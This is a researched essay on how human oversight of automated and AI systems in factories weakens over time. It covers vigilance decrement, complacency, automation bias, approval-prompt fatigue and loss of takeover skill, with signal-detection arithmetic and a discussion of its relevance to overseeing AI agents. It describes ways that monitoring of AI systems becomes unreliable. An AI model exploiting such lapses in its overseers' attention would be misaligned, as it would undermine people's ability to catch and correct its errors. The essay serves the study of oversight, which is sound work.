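# How human oversight of factory AI weakens over time, and what this means for overseeing AI agents

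## What people oversee on an automated factory floor

In human oversight of automation, a machine does the work and a person, the overseer, is responsible for detecting, diagnosing and correcting its errors. Factories rely on overseers because designers cannot foresee every fault. Most of the time the overseer has nothing to correct. If safety depends on the overseer catching errors, will that person still catch them after a year of smooth running?

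Factories are a useful place to study how human oversight weakens over time, because the same people watch the same equipment for months, and many of the errors they miss turn up later as a bad part or a stopped line. Psychologists and engineers have also studied plant operators for decades, which gives a point of comparison for the much newer job of supervising AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal, with little human direction at each step).

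### Four kinds of oversight

In the classic case, an operator in the control room of a refinery or chemical works watches over the cooling of a reactor. An automatic controller opens and closes a coolant valve to hold the temperature at a set value, and the operator sees the temperature, the valve position and any alarms on a screen. If a pipe slowly clogs, the controller keeps the temperature steady by opening the valve a little further each hour, until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to climb. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automatic control can hide a failure in this way. When a reading looks odd, the operator has to decide whether it comes from the process or from a faulty sensor, and can then switch the valve to manual control or shut the reactor down.

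In AI visual inspection, the overseer deals with one part at a time. *Artificial Intelligence-Based System for Product Inspection in Manufacturing (ID3)*, a case study from the EU's workplace safety and health agency (EU-OSHA), describes a German plant that makes circuit breakers and industrial switches. An automatic optical test checks each part's solder points and flags possible errors. Some flags are false, and each false flag used to mean a slow, tiring manual test for a worker. The plant therefore added an AI system that uses X-ray images and earlier production data to estimate whether a flagged error is real. If it probably is, the part goes to a separate workstation, where a worker tests it and confirms or rejects the AI's result. If it probably isn't, nobody tests the part by hand. The worker can therefore release a good part that the AI wrongly held back, but cannot stop a bad part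 that the AI wrongly cleared.

A collaborative robot is an industrial robot designed to share a workspace with people without a full safety fence. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* includes the robotic task of bin picking, in which a robot uses a camera to find and grasp parts in a bin. In a collaborative cell, the robot might pass each part to a worker who screws it into a housing. The worker sees the arm and the part directly, without a display, and decides whether the robot has picked the right part and whether it is safe to reach in. An emergency stop halts the arm. The worker has assembly work to do at the same time, so nobody watches the robot full time, and the worker may be the person who gets hurt if oversight fails.

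AI that plans maintenance and production puts the overseer further from the machinery. *The Real Bottleneck in Agentic AI Is Not the Model*, an opinion piece in Manufacturing Business Technology by a software vendor's co-founder, describes a system that detects signs of a failing bearing, books the repair, orders a replacement and changes the production plan. The co-founder proposes sorting the system's decisions by risk and novelty. Routine decisions go ahead automatically, less familiar ones wait briefly for confirmation, and a person reviews the risky or unusual ones before anything happens on the floor. A planner who receives an approval prompt (an AI agent's request for permission to take one action) typically sees a proposed repair slot and a reason for it, but not the bearing itself. The planner can refuse or choose another slot. When a routine decision goes ahead without a prompt,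 the planner can only find out afterwards and undo whatever can still be undone.

These jobs differ mostly in how much the machine does before a person has any input. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers on how people work with automation. It uses an established list of the steps a machine can take over: presenting information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The more of these steps a machine takes over, the higher its "degree of automation". The X-ray system analyses images and sorts parts, while the maintenance planner's system can go as far as placing an order. A higher degree lowers the overseer's workload, but Vu and colleagues report that it also brings a risk of poorer situation awareness (knowing what state a system is in, what that means and what will happen next) and a greater chance of missing a failure.

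Estimates of how common this work is vary widely. In the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Survey* (2026), which covers smart factories, 76% of manufacturers reported active use of vision systems, which automated inspection relies on. That is probably too high for manufacturing as a whole, since companies that answer a survey about smart factories are likely to be interested in them already. The OECD cites official EU statistics for 2024 in which only 2.7% of manufacturers with ten or more employees used AI for image recognition. The two figures also differ in country, year and perhaps what respondents counted as AI, but those differences are unlikely to fully explain such a large gap.

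### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits long before factories used today's AI, but little in the argument depends on the kind of machine. Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the hardest part, which is whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, and has to take over when conditions become abnormal. But the automation has removed the everyday work through which operators used to learn the process, so they get too little practice to do this well.

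Operators lose their timing in manual control when they don't use it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions and let the output settle smoothly, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. A former expert who has spent years watching a screen may now control the plant like a beginner. When the output starts to swing, this operator can't easily tell whether the plant is misbehaving or the last correction was too strong. People usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than they would during normal operation.

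Diagnosis also suffers without practice, because people recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the result, which a classroom course cannot replace. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. EU-OSHA has a similar concern about the German inspection plant. It expects experienced inspectors to keep their skill, since they still test the parts that the AI holds back, but thinks that newcomers could find the skill hard to acquire. This forecast is based on interviews at a plant that had only recently installed the system, not on measurements of anyone's skill.

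Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to switch suddenly from monitoring to handling an emergency doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. When someone who has been watching a process instead of controlling it takes over slowly or poorly, researchers now call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

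A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, yet asks a person to check them. The person can't redo the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A planner who receives an AI-generated schedule has much the same problem. According to the OECD, these systems use live data to weigh the risk of breakdown, the cost of downtime and the savings from grouping similar batches. The planner may notice that a schedule looks strange, but will struggle to tell whether a normal-looking one is wrong.

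Some operators seem to have felt their skills declining. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it doesn't estimate how much worse operators become or how quickly. It does make a testable prediction that the problem should be worst in the plants where automation works best, because frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice in their normal work. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a reassessment three decades later, used case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained. These case studies are good evidence that the problem persists, but they can't show how many errors it lets through.

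### Lost ability or a changed threshold

An inspector who misses more faults than a year ago may have become worse at seeing them, or may want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, first developed for radar, can distinguish these explanations using two rates. The hit rate, $H$, is the share of real faults that the inspector flags. The false-alarm rate, $F$, is the share of sound items that the inspector flags.

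In this theory, each item gives the inspector an impression of how faulty it looks, which can be written as a number. The numbers for sound items form a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those for faulty items form a bell curve of the same width centred on a higher value, $d'$. The inspector flags every item whose number is above a threshold, $t$. The distance $d'$ between the centres of the curves is the inspector's sensitivity, which measures how well he or she tells faulty items from sound ones. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves is the criterion, $c$, which measures how much evidence the inspector requires before reporting a fault.

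Nobody can observe these curves directly, but $H$ and $F$ are enough to work them out. Let $z(p)$ be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The share of sound items above the threshold is $F$, which means that $t = -z(F)$. The share of faulty items above it is $H$, which means that $d' - t = z(H)$. Putting these together gives

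$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = t - \frac{d'}{2} = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive one means that the inspector is reluctant to report faults.

Suppose an inspector begins the year with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and ends it with rates of 0.80 and 0.02. The last two rows of the table assume a batch of 10,000 parts, 100 of them faulty.

| | Start of year | End of year |
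|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, $H$ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate, $F$ | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 2.93 | 2.90 |
| Criterion, $c$ | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Faults that escape | 10 | 20 |
| Sound parts wrongly flagged | 495 | 198 |

Sensitivity has barely changed, so the inspector can tell good parts from bad about as well as before. But the inspector now requires much more evidence before rejecting a part, and twice as many faults escape. A manager might easily mistake this for an improvement, because the share of parts judged correctly has risen from about 95% to about 98% and the plant wastes far less time on false alarms. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 0.05 while the hit rate fell to 0.80, sensitivity would have dropped to 2.49, and the inspector would have become worse at the task. The hit rate is 0.80 in both cases, so telling them apart also requires the false-alarm rate.

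A stricter criterion is sometimes correct. If a machine earlier on the line improves and faults become rarer, an inspector who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes down should ask for more evidence before flagging a part. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, the best criterion satisfies

$$d'c = \ln\left(\frac{\text{sound items}}{\text{faulty items}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

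If the inspector's first criterion was right and the consequences of errors haven't changed, the shift in the table would suit a plant where faults had become about 3.4 times rarer. If faults are as common as before, the inspector is passing parts that should be stopped. The same reasoning applies to complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate and the stakes justify, so diagnosing it requires knowing that rate.

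The hit rate is hard to measure because someone has to find the faults that the inspector missed. Records from the German plant's workstation could show how often the AI holds back a good part, but not how often it clears a bad one. A decline is also hard to detect in small samples, since with only 100 real faults at the start of the year and 100 at the end, a fall in the hit rate from 0.90 to 0.80 is barely distinguishable from chance.

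### Minutes, weeks and years

Attention can weaken within minutes. Bainbridge, drawing on experiments from the 1940s and 1950s, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep paying effective attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. People become less likely to notice rare signals the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

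Habit and trust probably change over weeks, but this is a rough guess, and the factory sources didn't time it. Managers at the German plant told EU-OSHA that trust in a machine develops only with longer use, and that distrust can grow in the same way. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once the automatic system had worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing them. The Manufacturing Business Technology article describes a similar problem with approval prompts, where operators who have to approve every reorder and schedule change stop reading the requests and click approve out of habit.

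Skill and staffing change over months and years. Vu and colleagues say that, over the long term, successful automation leads people to rely more on the system and to lose process knowledge through inactivity. Staffing changes can also weaken oversight without anyone intending it. Inspectors at the German plant had fewer parts to test and sensibly spent the time on other tasks, but a plant that reorganises around those freed hours may not have them available if the AI starts to fail. The slowest change happens between generations of operators. It may not show until the last people who ran the process by hand have retired, so a laboratory session of an hour or two could not detect it.

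## How attention falls when people watch a reliable machine

The loss of attention within minutes is the easiest of these changes to study in a laboratory, and psychologists have measured it since the 1940s. The work began with British airborne radar observers, who looked for the blips of German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about tank crews and similar teams, reports that these observers were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard, yet missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it in a laboratory.

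### The vigilance decrement

In Mackworth's clock test, a six-inch pointer moved in a circle over a plain white surface, one step every second. Participants had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* describes several versions of the test, in which people watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

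*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that participants' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session, then declined more slowly until the end. In many later experiments, the whole decline took only 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, redraws results from three early laboratories, where people caught only roughly 67% to 85% of the signals even at the start and roughly 50% to 75% by the end.

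A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance completely. In another version, a telephone message after an hour encouraged people to try harder, and their detection improved sharply. It's unclear whether the encouragement or the interruption caused the improvement. *The vigilance decrement* attributes it to the interruption and adds that simply urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Shalev reports that Mackworth also saw no improvement when he told some participants to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone.

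Observers also catch a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so improving a machine makes its overseer less likely to catch each remaining failure. Suppose engineers cut a machine's failures from 100 a year to 10, and the share that the overseer misses rises from 10% to 30%. Missed failures fall from 10 a year to 3, so the plant is safer. But the overseer now catches only 70% of failures, and a safety calculation that still assumes 90% will be wrong.

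People also detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when ordinary items go past faster, which is a problem for inspectors on a fast conveyor. The evidence conflicts for control rooms with many displays. In one experiment, people watched three displays at once and their performance began to decline from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

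As with the inspector's missed faults, a fall in detections could mean lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion. False alarms often fall along with hits during a watch, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that many observers keep their sensitivity but become more reluctant to report, perhaps because they learn how rare the signals are. According to the chapter, sensitivity itself falls only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of items. The 2025 historical review questions some of those losses too, because an observer who stopped attending for part of the time would produce similar results.

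To see why, return to the inspector who began the year with a sensitivity of 2.93 and a criterion of 0.18. Suppose that this inspector's mind is elsewhere for a fifth of the shift and flags nothing during that time, but works exactly as before for the rest. The hit rate falls from 0.90 to 0.72 and the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.04, which gives

$$d' = z(0.72) - z(0.04) \approx 0.58 + 1.75 = 2.33$$

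$$c = -\frac{z(0.72) + z(0.04)}{2} \approx 0.58$$

While looking, the inspector sees as well as before and is no more reluctant to report faults, though a manager would conclude that the inspector now sees less well and has become more reluctant. A break might help, but better lighting or new instructions about borderline parts probably wouldn't help much.

Recent experiments give this idea some support. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that traced the decline in vigilance to a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention. In two later studies that used the same method, only the criterion and the lapses reliably predicted the decline.

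### Exhaustion or boredom

Psychologists disagree about why attention fades. Some think watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can restore it. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments consistent with this view, including some in which attention declined more steeply on harder tasks and others in which lost sleep made the decline worse.

Other researchers think watching is too dull to hold people's attention, so their minds wander. People report more off-task thoughts the longer they watch, and they perform better when experimenters make the task more varied or engaging. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early versions of this account could not easily explain why people find watching tiring and stressful. The versions based on mind-wandering explain this better.

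Both camps could be right at different workloads. In one experiment, people's performance declined over time on an easy task and a hard one but held steady on a task in between, though researchers haven't always been able to replicate this. A newer proposal is that people have a constant supply of attention but gradually lose control over where it goes. On a related view, people keep weighing the task against more rewarding things to do or think about, though they aren't necessarily aware of doing so. If so, even a well-rested operator would struggle to stay attentive in a quiet control room, because watching a steady line on a screen offers so little reward.

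The psychologist Peter Hancock makes a more basic objection. He argues that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters assign people a watch they have no stake in. In support of this, one study found that people who read mammograms, where a miss could be fatal, showed no loss of sensitivity over time. But drivers of automated cars get worse at detecting critical events as a drive goes on, even in realistic tests, and people doing military surveillance show similar declines. An operator who watches a stable reactor is probably more like the driver than the mammogram reader, who has a new image to interpret every few minutes or less.

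### Complacency

Mackworth's participants had no machine to rely on and, in most versions of the experiment, no other task, whereas an overseer usually has both. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) recreated the overseer's situation with 40 participants and a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. Over four 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for the others.

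After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine's reliability kept changing. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so people may become complacent about a steady machine even if it isn't very good. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability, so boredom alone can't explain the result. People stopped checking the machine when they had other tasks to attend to.

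Aviation incident reports show a similar pattern. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, includes an analysis of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992. Failure to monitor was the main problem with situation awareness, most often because another task distracted the pilots. Such reports can't show how often distracted pilots still monitored well, since those flights produced no incident.

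Some people seem more prone to complacency than others. Gawron describes an experiment with 40 students who first filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to everyday automation, such as cash machines. Those who scored as more prone to complacency were worse at catching an automated system's failures. They were also worse at a manual tracking task, so their scores may partly reflect being less attentive in general.

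*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) combines findings like these into a model in which complacency depends on the person, the situation and the machine, with attention at the centre. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes how complacency could build up over time. After checking the machine's output many times and finding it correct, an operator trusts the machine more and puts less effort into checking. Nothing usually goes wrong, because the machine is mostly right, so checking less seems like a good decision and the operator cuts back further.

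An operator who checks less also sees less of the evidence that might change their mind. Suppose a machine makes one mistake in every 200 decisions. An operator who checks everything will find about five mistakes in 1,000 decisions. One who checks a fifth of them, and assumes the rest are fine, will find about one and conclude that the machine is five times as reliable as it is. That belief seems to justify checking even less. This continues until the operator notices a failure, trusts the machine much less, and starts checking more again.

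Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice can't overcome it. This may be because a reliable machine rarely makes errors, so people who work with it get little practice at catching them.

Manzey and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which engineering students supervised much as an operator supervises a process plant. When a fault occurred, an automated aid named its cause. The students could check this diagnosis by opening tank levels, flow readings and graphs before they sent a repair order. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and to check its diagnoses. In an experiment with 88 students, the aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Half of the students had also seen it fail once at the start.

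Only 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. They kept checking this thoroughly until the end, even though their trust in the aid slowly recovered.

A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to accept a wrong one. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 after 20. That difference could easily be chance, but it runs against the loop's prediction. Students did come to trust the aid more while it worked well, but they did not check the necessary readings significantly less. The evidence for how a failure affects people is therefore good, but there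 is only weak evidence that complacency builds up slowly between failures. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually take months or years to develop in real work, and even their longer sessions simulated only two hours of it.

Some students looked at the right readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another experiment, 18 of 42 students with an aid followed its first wrong diagnosis, while 13 of 14 who worked without one identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to spot the mistake. On average, students who followed the wrong diagnosis spent less time on each reading than those who caught it, and no more than they had spent when the aid was right. In the 88-student experiment, 5 of the 11 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had made a complete check, but 4 of those 5 couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. This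 is a kind of automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when other available evidence contradicts it. Bainbridge described something similar in operators who write down numbers without noticing them. A factory's log of which screens an operator opens therefore doesn't show whether the operator took anything in.

### When checking less is the right choice

An operator who rarely checks a machine may still be doing a good job. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. Watching a reliable machine takes attention away from other tasks, and even an operator who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some failures. On this view, researchers should first work out how often an ideal operator would check.

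A simple model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that an operator glances at a machine every $T$ minutes, and that each glance costs $k$ minutes of other work and always reveals a failure if there is one. The machine fails at a rate of $\lambda$ per minute, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs the equivalent of $D$ minutes of work. A failure begins, on average, halfway between two glances, so it goes unnoticed for $T/2$ minutes. The total cost per minute is

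$$\frac{k}{T} + \frac{\lambda D T}{2}$$

and the interval that makes this as small as possible is

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{\lambda D}}$$

If a glance takes one minute, each minute that a failure goes unnoticed loses 20 minutes of work, and the machine fails once in 1,000 minutes, the operator should look every 10 minutes. If engineers then make the machine 100 times more reliable, the best interval becomes 100 minutes. The average failure now goes unnoticed for 50 minutes instead of 5, but the total time lost to failures and glances has fallen to a tenth of what it was. Someone who measured only how quickly the operator noticed failures would find the operator ten times slower and might well blame complacency.

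The best interval between checks depends as much on the harm caused by delay as on the failure rate. If failures become 100 times rarer but each minute of delay does 100 times more harm, the best interval stays the same. So a good record doesn't by itself justify rare checks on a reactor that could overheat in ten minutes.

To address this objection, Manzey and colleagues worked out which readings a student needed to confirm each diagnosis. In their 56-student experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening more than 90% of the essential ones. The researchers see this as students becoming more efficient, which seems right. Students cut corners more clearly on the most complex faults, where a full check meant trying out control actions as well as opening readings. Those with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip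 those actions. Moray and Inagaki's argument can justify looking rarely, but it doesn't apply to the students who looked at the right readings without noticing what they showed.

### Taking over after watching

An overseer who notices a failure may still have to run the process by hand. In a 1997 paper quoted by Gawron, David Kaber and Mica Endsley listed several parts of the out-of-the-loop problem: operators miss changes in the system, trust the computer too much, lose situation awareness and lose manual skill. Any of these could slow a takeover, so measuring its speed doesn't show which one to fix.

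In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how people take over from automation by giving them an automated aid for a planning task and later removing it. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, people then took longer to reach a decision than they had before using the aid. The slowdown was greatest in a group whose expert system worked much like an aid that chooses a course of action and carries it out once the person agrees. The study was used to argue for intermediate automation, which does part of the work and leaves the person some of the decisions.

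Manzey and colleagues had 56 students run the life-support system by hand for 40 minutes. For the next two hours, one group continued by hand while the other students each used one of three aids. The simplest aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the steps to fix it, and the most automated one carried out those steps as soon as the student approved. All the students then returned to manual control for a final 40 minutes.

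While the aids worked, students with the most automated one identified faults in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two, and kept oxygen in the safe range for more of the time than those whose aid only diagnosed. After the researchers removed the aids, students who had used the two simpler ones controlled the oxygen better than at the start, probably because they had kept practising, while those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse. None of the groups got worse at diagnosing faults. Manzey and colleagues describe this as weak evidence that using automation makes people worse at taking over, and suggest that an experiment this short might underestimate the effect.

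A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, and ranked them again by how well people performed, how heavy they found the workload and how much situation awareness they had. It then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. If $C$ is the number of pairs of conditions that two rankings put in the same order, and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, then without ties

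$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A value of 1 means that the outcome always rises with more automation, and a value of −1 means that it always falls.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation helped while the machine worked but hurt after it broke down. The effects on workload and situation awareness had borderline statistical significance, and results often differed between experiments. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two.

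These numbers measure the direction and consistency of the effect, but not its size. Two conditions received different ranks if the difference between them was statistically significant, so an experiment in which full automation slowed takeover by two seconds could score the same as one in which it slowed takeover by two minutes.

The harm to takeover looked much worse in experiments comparing machines that only analyse information with machines that also choose what to do. The average tau in these experiments was −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six experiments measured takeover, both came from Manzey's group, and one was the experiment with the weak effect. People may well stay better prepared when they choose the actions themselves, but −0.90 is an unreliable basis for a design rule.

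In an earlier experiment with nearly the same life-support simulation, students even took over better with the most automated aid. That aid announced its plan and waited a fixed time for the student to veto it. Students gained nothing by approving quickly, and they spent more time checking the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make this result hard to interpret. If the result holds up, some of the harm from high automation may come from letting people save time by skipping the check.

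### Students and nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that designers of complex plants shouldn't rely on this meta-analysis. They note that only four of its 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They add their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the plant's control room. It compared four levels of automation, which differed in how much of the operating procedures the system carried out itself.

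More automation did not significantly change the nuclear operators' routine performance or workload, but it improved their situation awareness. The improvement was large, with the level of automation accounting for about 30% of the variation that other factors in the experiment did not explain. The older experiments with non-students also fit the laboratory pattern poorly. Automation had no effect on air traffic controllers on any measure, and military personnel who routed drones performed worse with more automation even when nothing had failed. Only airline pilots showed the expected benefit during routine operation.

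This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict how a plant's operators will respond to more automation. It has much less bearing on how well operators take over manually after a breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning report no measure of this for the nuclear operators, and of the four older experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers measured it. That experiment found no effect, but it is only one experiment.

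The experiment with airline pilots also showed a harm from automation that the meta-analysis didn't count as a takeover problem. The pilots flew a realistic simulator with an aid that identified ice on the wings or tail. When the aid was right, they made more correct decisions than pilots without one. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots without one, according to Manzey and colleagues, and the harm was greater if the aid also recommended what to do. Wrong advice isn't the same as a complete breakdown, but the result shows that professionals in a realistic setting can also do worse when a more automated system fails.

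Kaber wanted to keep using levels of automation to predict how people will perform. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, he accepted that the experiments disagree and that the existing models may describe operators in complex systems poorly. He proposed refining the levels because designers find them handy and have nothing better, and he cited the official levels of driving automation as a sign of their usefulness. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model that predicts poorly isn't very handy, and that adding detail is unlikely to fix a faulty idea.

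They also report that several airlines tried policies based on fixed levels of automation and dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that can't be ranked from least to most automated. At a workshop on automated drilling in 2014, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. These examples show that a single scale can describe real equipment poorly, but not whether pilots or drillers do worse at taking over when they have left more of the work to the machine.

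Both sides want more research in realistic settings. It would be useful for factories, which don't closely match either kind of experiment. Licensed nuclear operators have long training and work in crews, while the students had a few hours of practice. Someone who learned to run an inspection station in a week may have more in common with the students. Factory workers' other tasks also matter. Automation may have improved the nuclear operators' situation awareness by freeing them to look at the rest of the plant, although Jamieson and Skraaning don't test this explanation. Inspectors at the German switch factory spent the time the AI saved on other tasks, and in the 1993 flight simulation, other tasks drew people's attention away from the machine.

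## How an AI's verdict changes quality inspection

An inspector who works with an AI gets its verdict on every part, often before looking at the part. Researchers who know which parts are faulty can count how often inspectors correct the AI's errors and how often they overrule it when it is right.

### From image to decision

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) recreated a real inspection job at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. A worker compares a photograph of a circuit board with one of a faultless board. An AI model has already scored the inspected board's quality from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless), and a score below 90 suggests a defect. The worker looks for missing, wrong or faulty components, then approves or rejects the board.

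Choosing a threshold involves the same trade-off as setting an inspector's criterion. Raising the threshold to 95 would make the AI flag more defective boards but also more good ones. If a station shows only "pass" or "fail", the inspector can't see how close the decision was. Scores of 89 and 5 would both appear as "fail", though the verdict on the 89 is much more likely to be wrong.

The inspector can add information that the AI lacks. Senoner and colleagues say that dust and changes in lighting can cause wrong predictions, and a worker who recognises dust can ignore it. Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025), in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, propose showing inspectors results over time, because defects that recur at regular intervals can reveal a problem in production. They developed this proposal with manufacturers over two years but haven't yet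 tested it in a factory.

None of this helps if the inspector doesn't examine the part. If a worker sees a score of 98, glances at the board and approves it, the factory's records will show that both an AI and a person checked it, even though only the AI did.

### Missed defects and needless rejects

Automation bias can cause an inspector to make two kinds of error, which *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) calls omission and commission. An inspector makes an error of omission by passing a defective part because the AI didn't flag it, and an error of commission by rejecting a good part because the AI flagged it. Rejecting a good part wastes the part, or at least the time needed to retest it. A missed defect may reach a customer, and the factory might not hear about it for months.

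*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments that measured both errors in a simulated chocolate factory. Each experiment had 30 participants, mostly students. They looked at photographs of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds for each to decide whether one of the bars had a small fault, such as a fracture or a hair. Before each photograph, they read whether a simulated AI had found a fault. The AI's verdict was right 80% of the time.

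Experiment 2 used only the faults that were hardest to spot. With only the AI's verdict to help them, people missed 43% of the faults in moulds that the AI had cleared and about 32% in moulds that it had flagged. They rejected 9.5% of the sound moulds that it had flagged and 2.8% of those it had cleared. These gaps don't show how much harm the wrong verdicts did, because correct warnings may also have made people search harder. In Experiment 1, people did some of the work without AI, and their overall error rate was about the same as when they had its verdict.

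Wrong advice has had a much larger effect in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports a similar effect among people who classified images of dark and light cells. Those with a simulated AI misclassified about 35% of the images on which it was wrong, while those without one misclassified 4% of similar images.

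The chocolate task may have produced less automation bias because its faults were hard to find but easy to recognise. Once people had spotted a fracture, they had little reason to defer to the AI. Rating a mammogram takes more judgement, so an AI's suggestion can influence the radiologist more. A factory inspector who must decide whether a scratch is deep enough to matter probably faces a similar judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

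### When defects become rare

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. People missed these targets even though they stayed in view during the search, unlike the skipped step on Mackworth's clock, which was over in a second.

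In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain that rarity mostly changes how much evidence people need before they report a target (their criterion). It has little effect on how well they can tell targets from non-targets (their sensitivity). On a leading account, people who expect few targets also stop searching sooner. Mind wandering may contribute too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) drew that conclusion from testing 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of images. Mind wandering and a change in criterion are hard to tell apart, because lapses of attention can look like a stricter criterion.

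The effect also seems to depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Feedback probably shows people how rare the targets are. It's unclear what this means for factories. Inspectors there seldom find out whether a part they approved was good, but they have months to notice how rarely they find a bad one.

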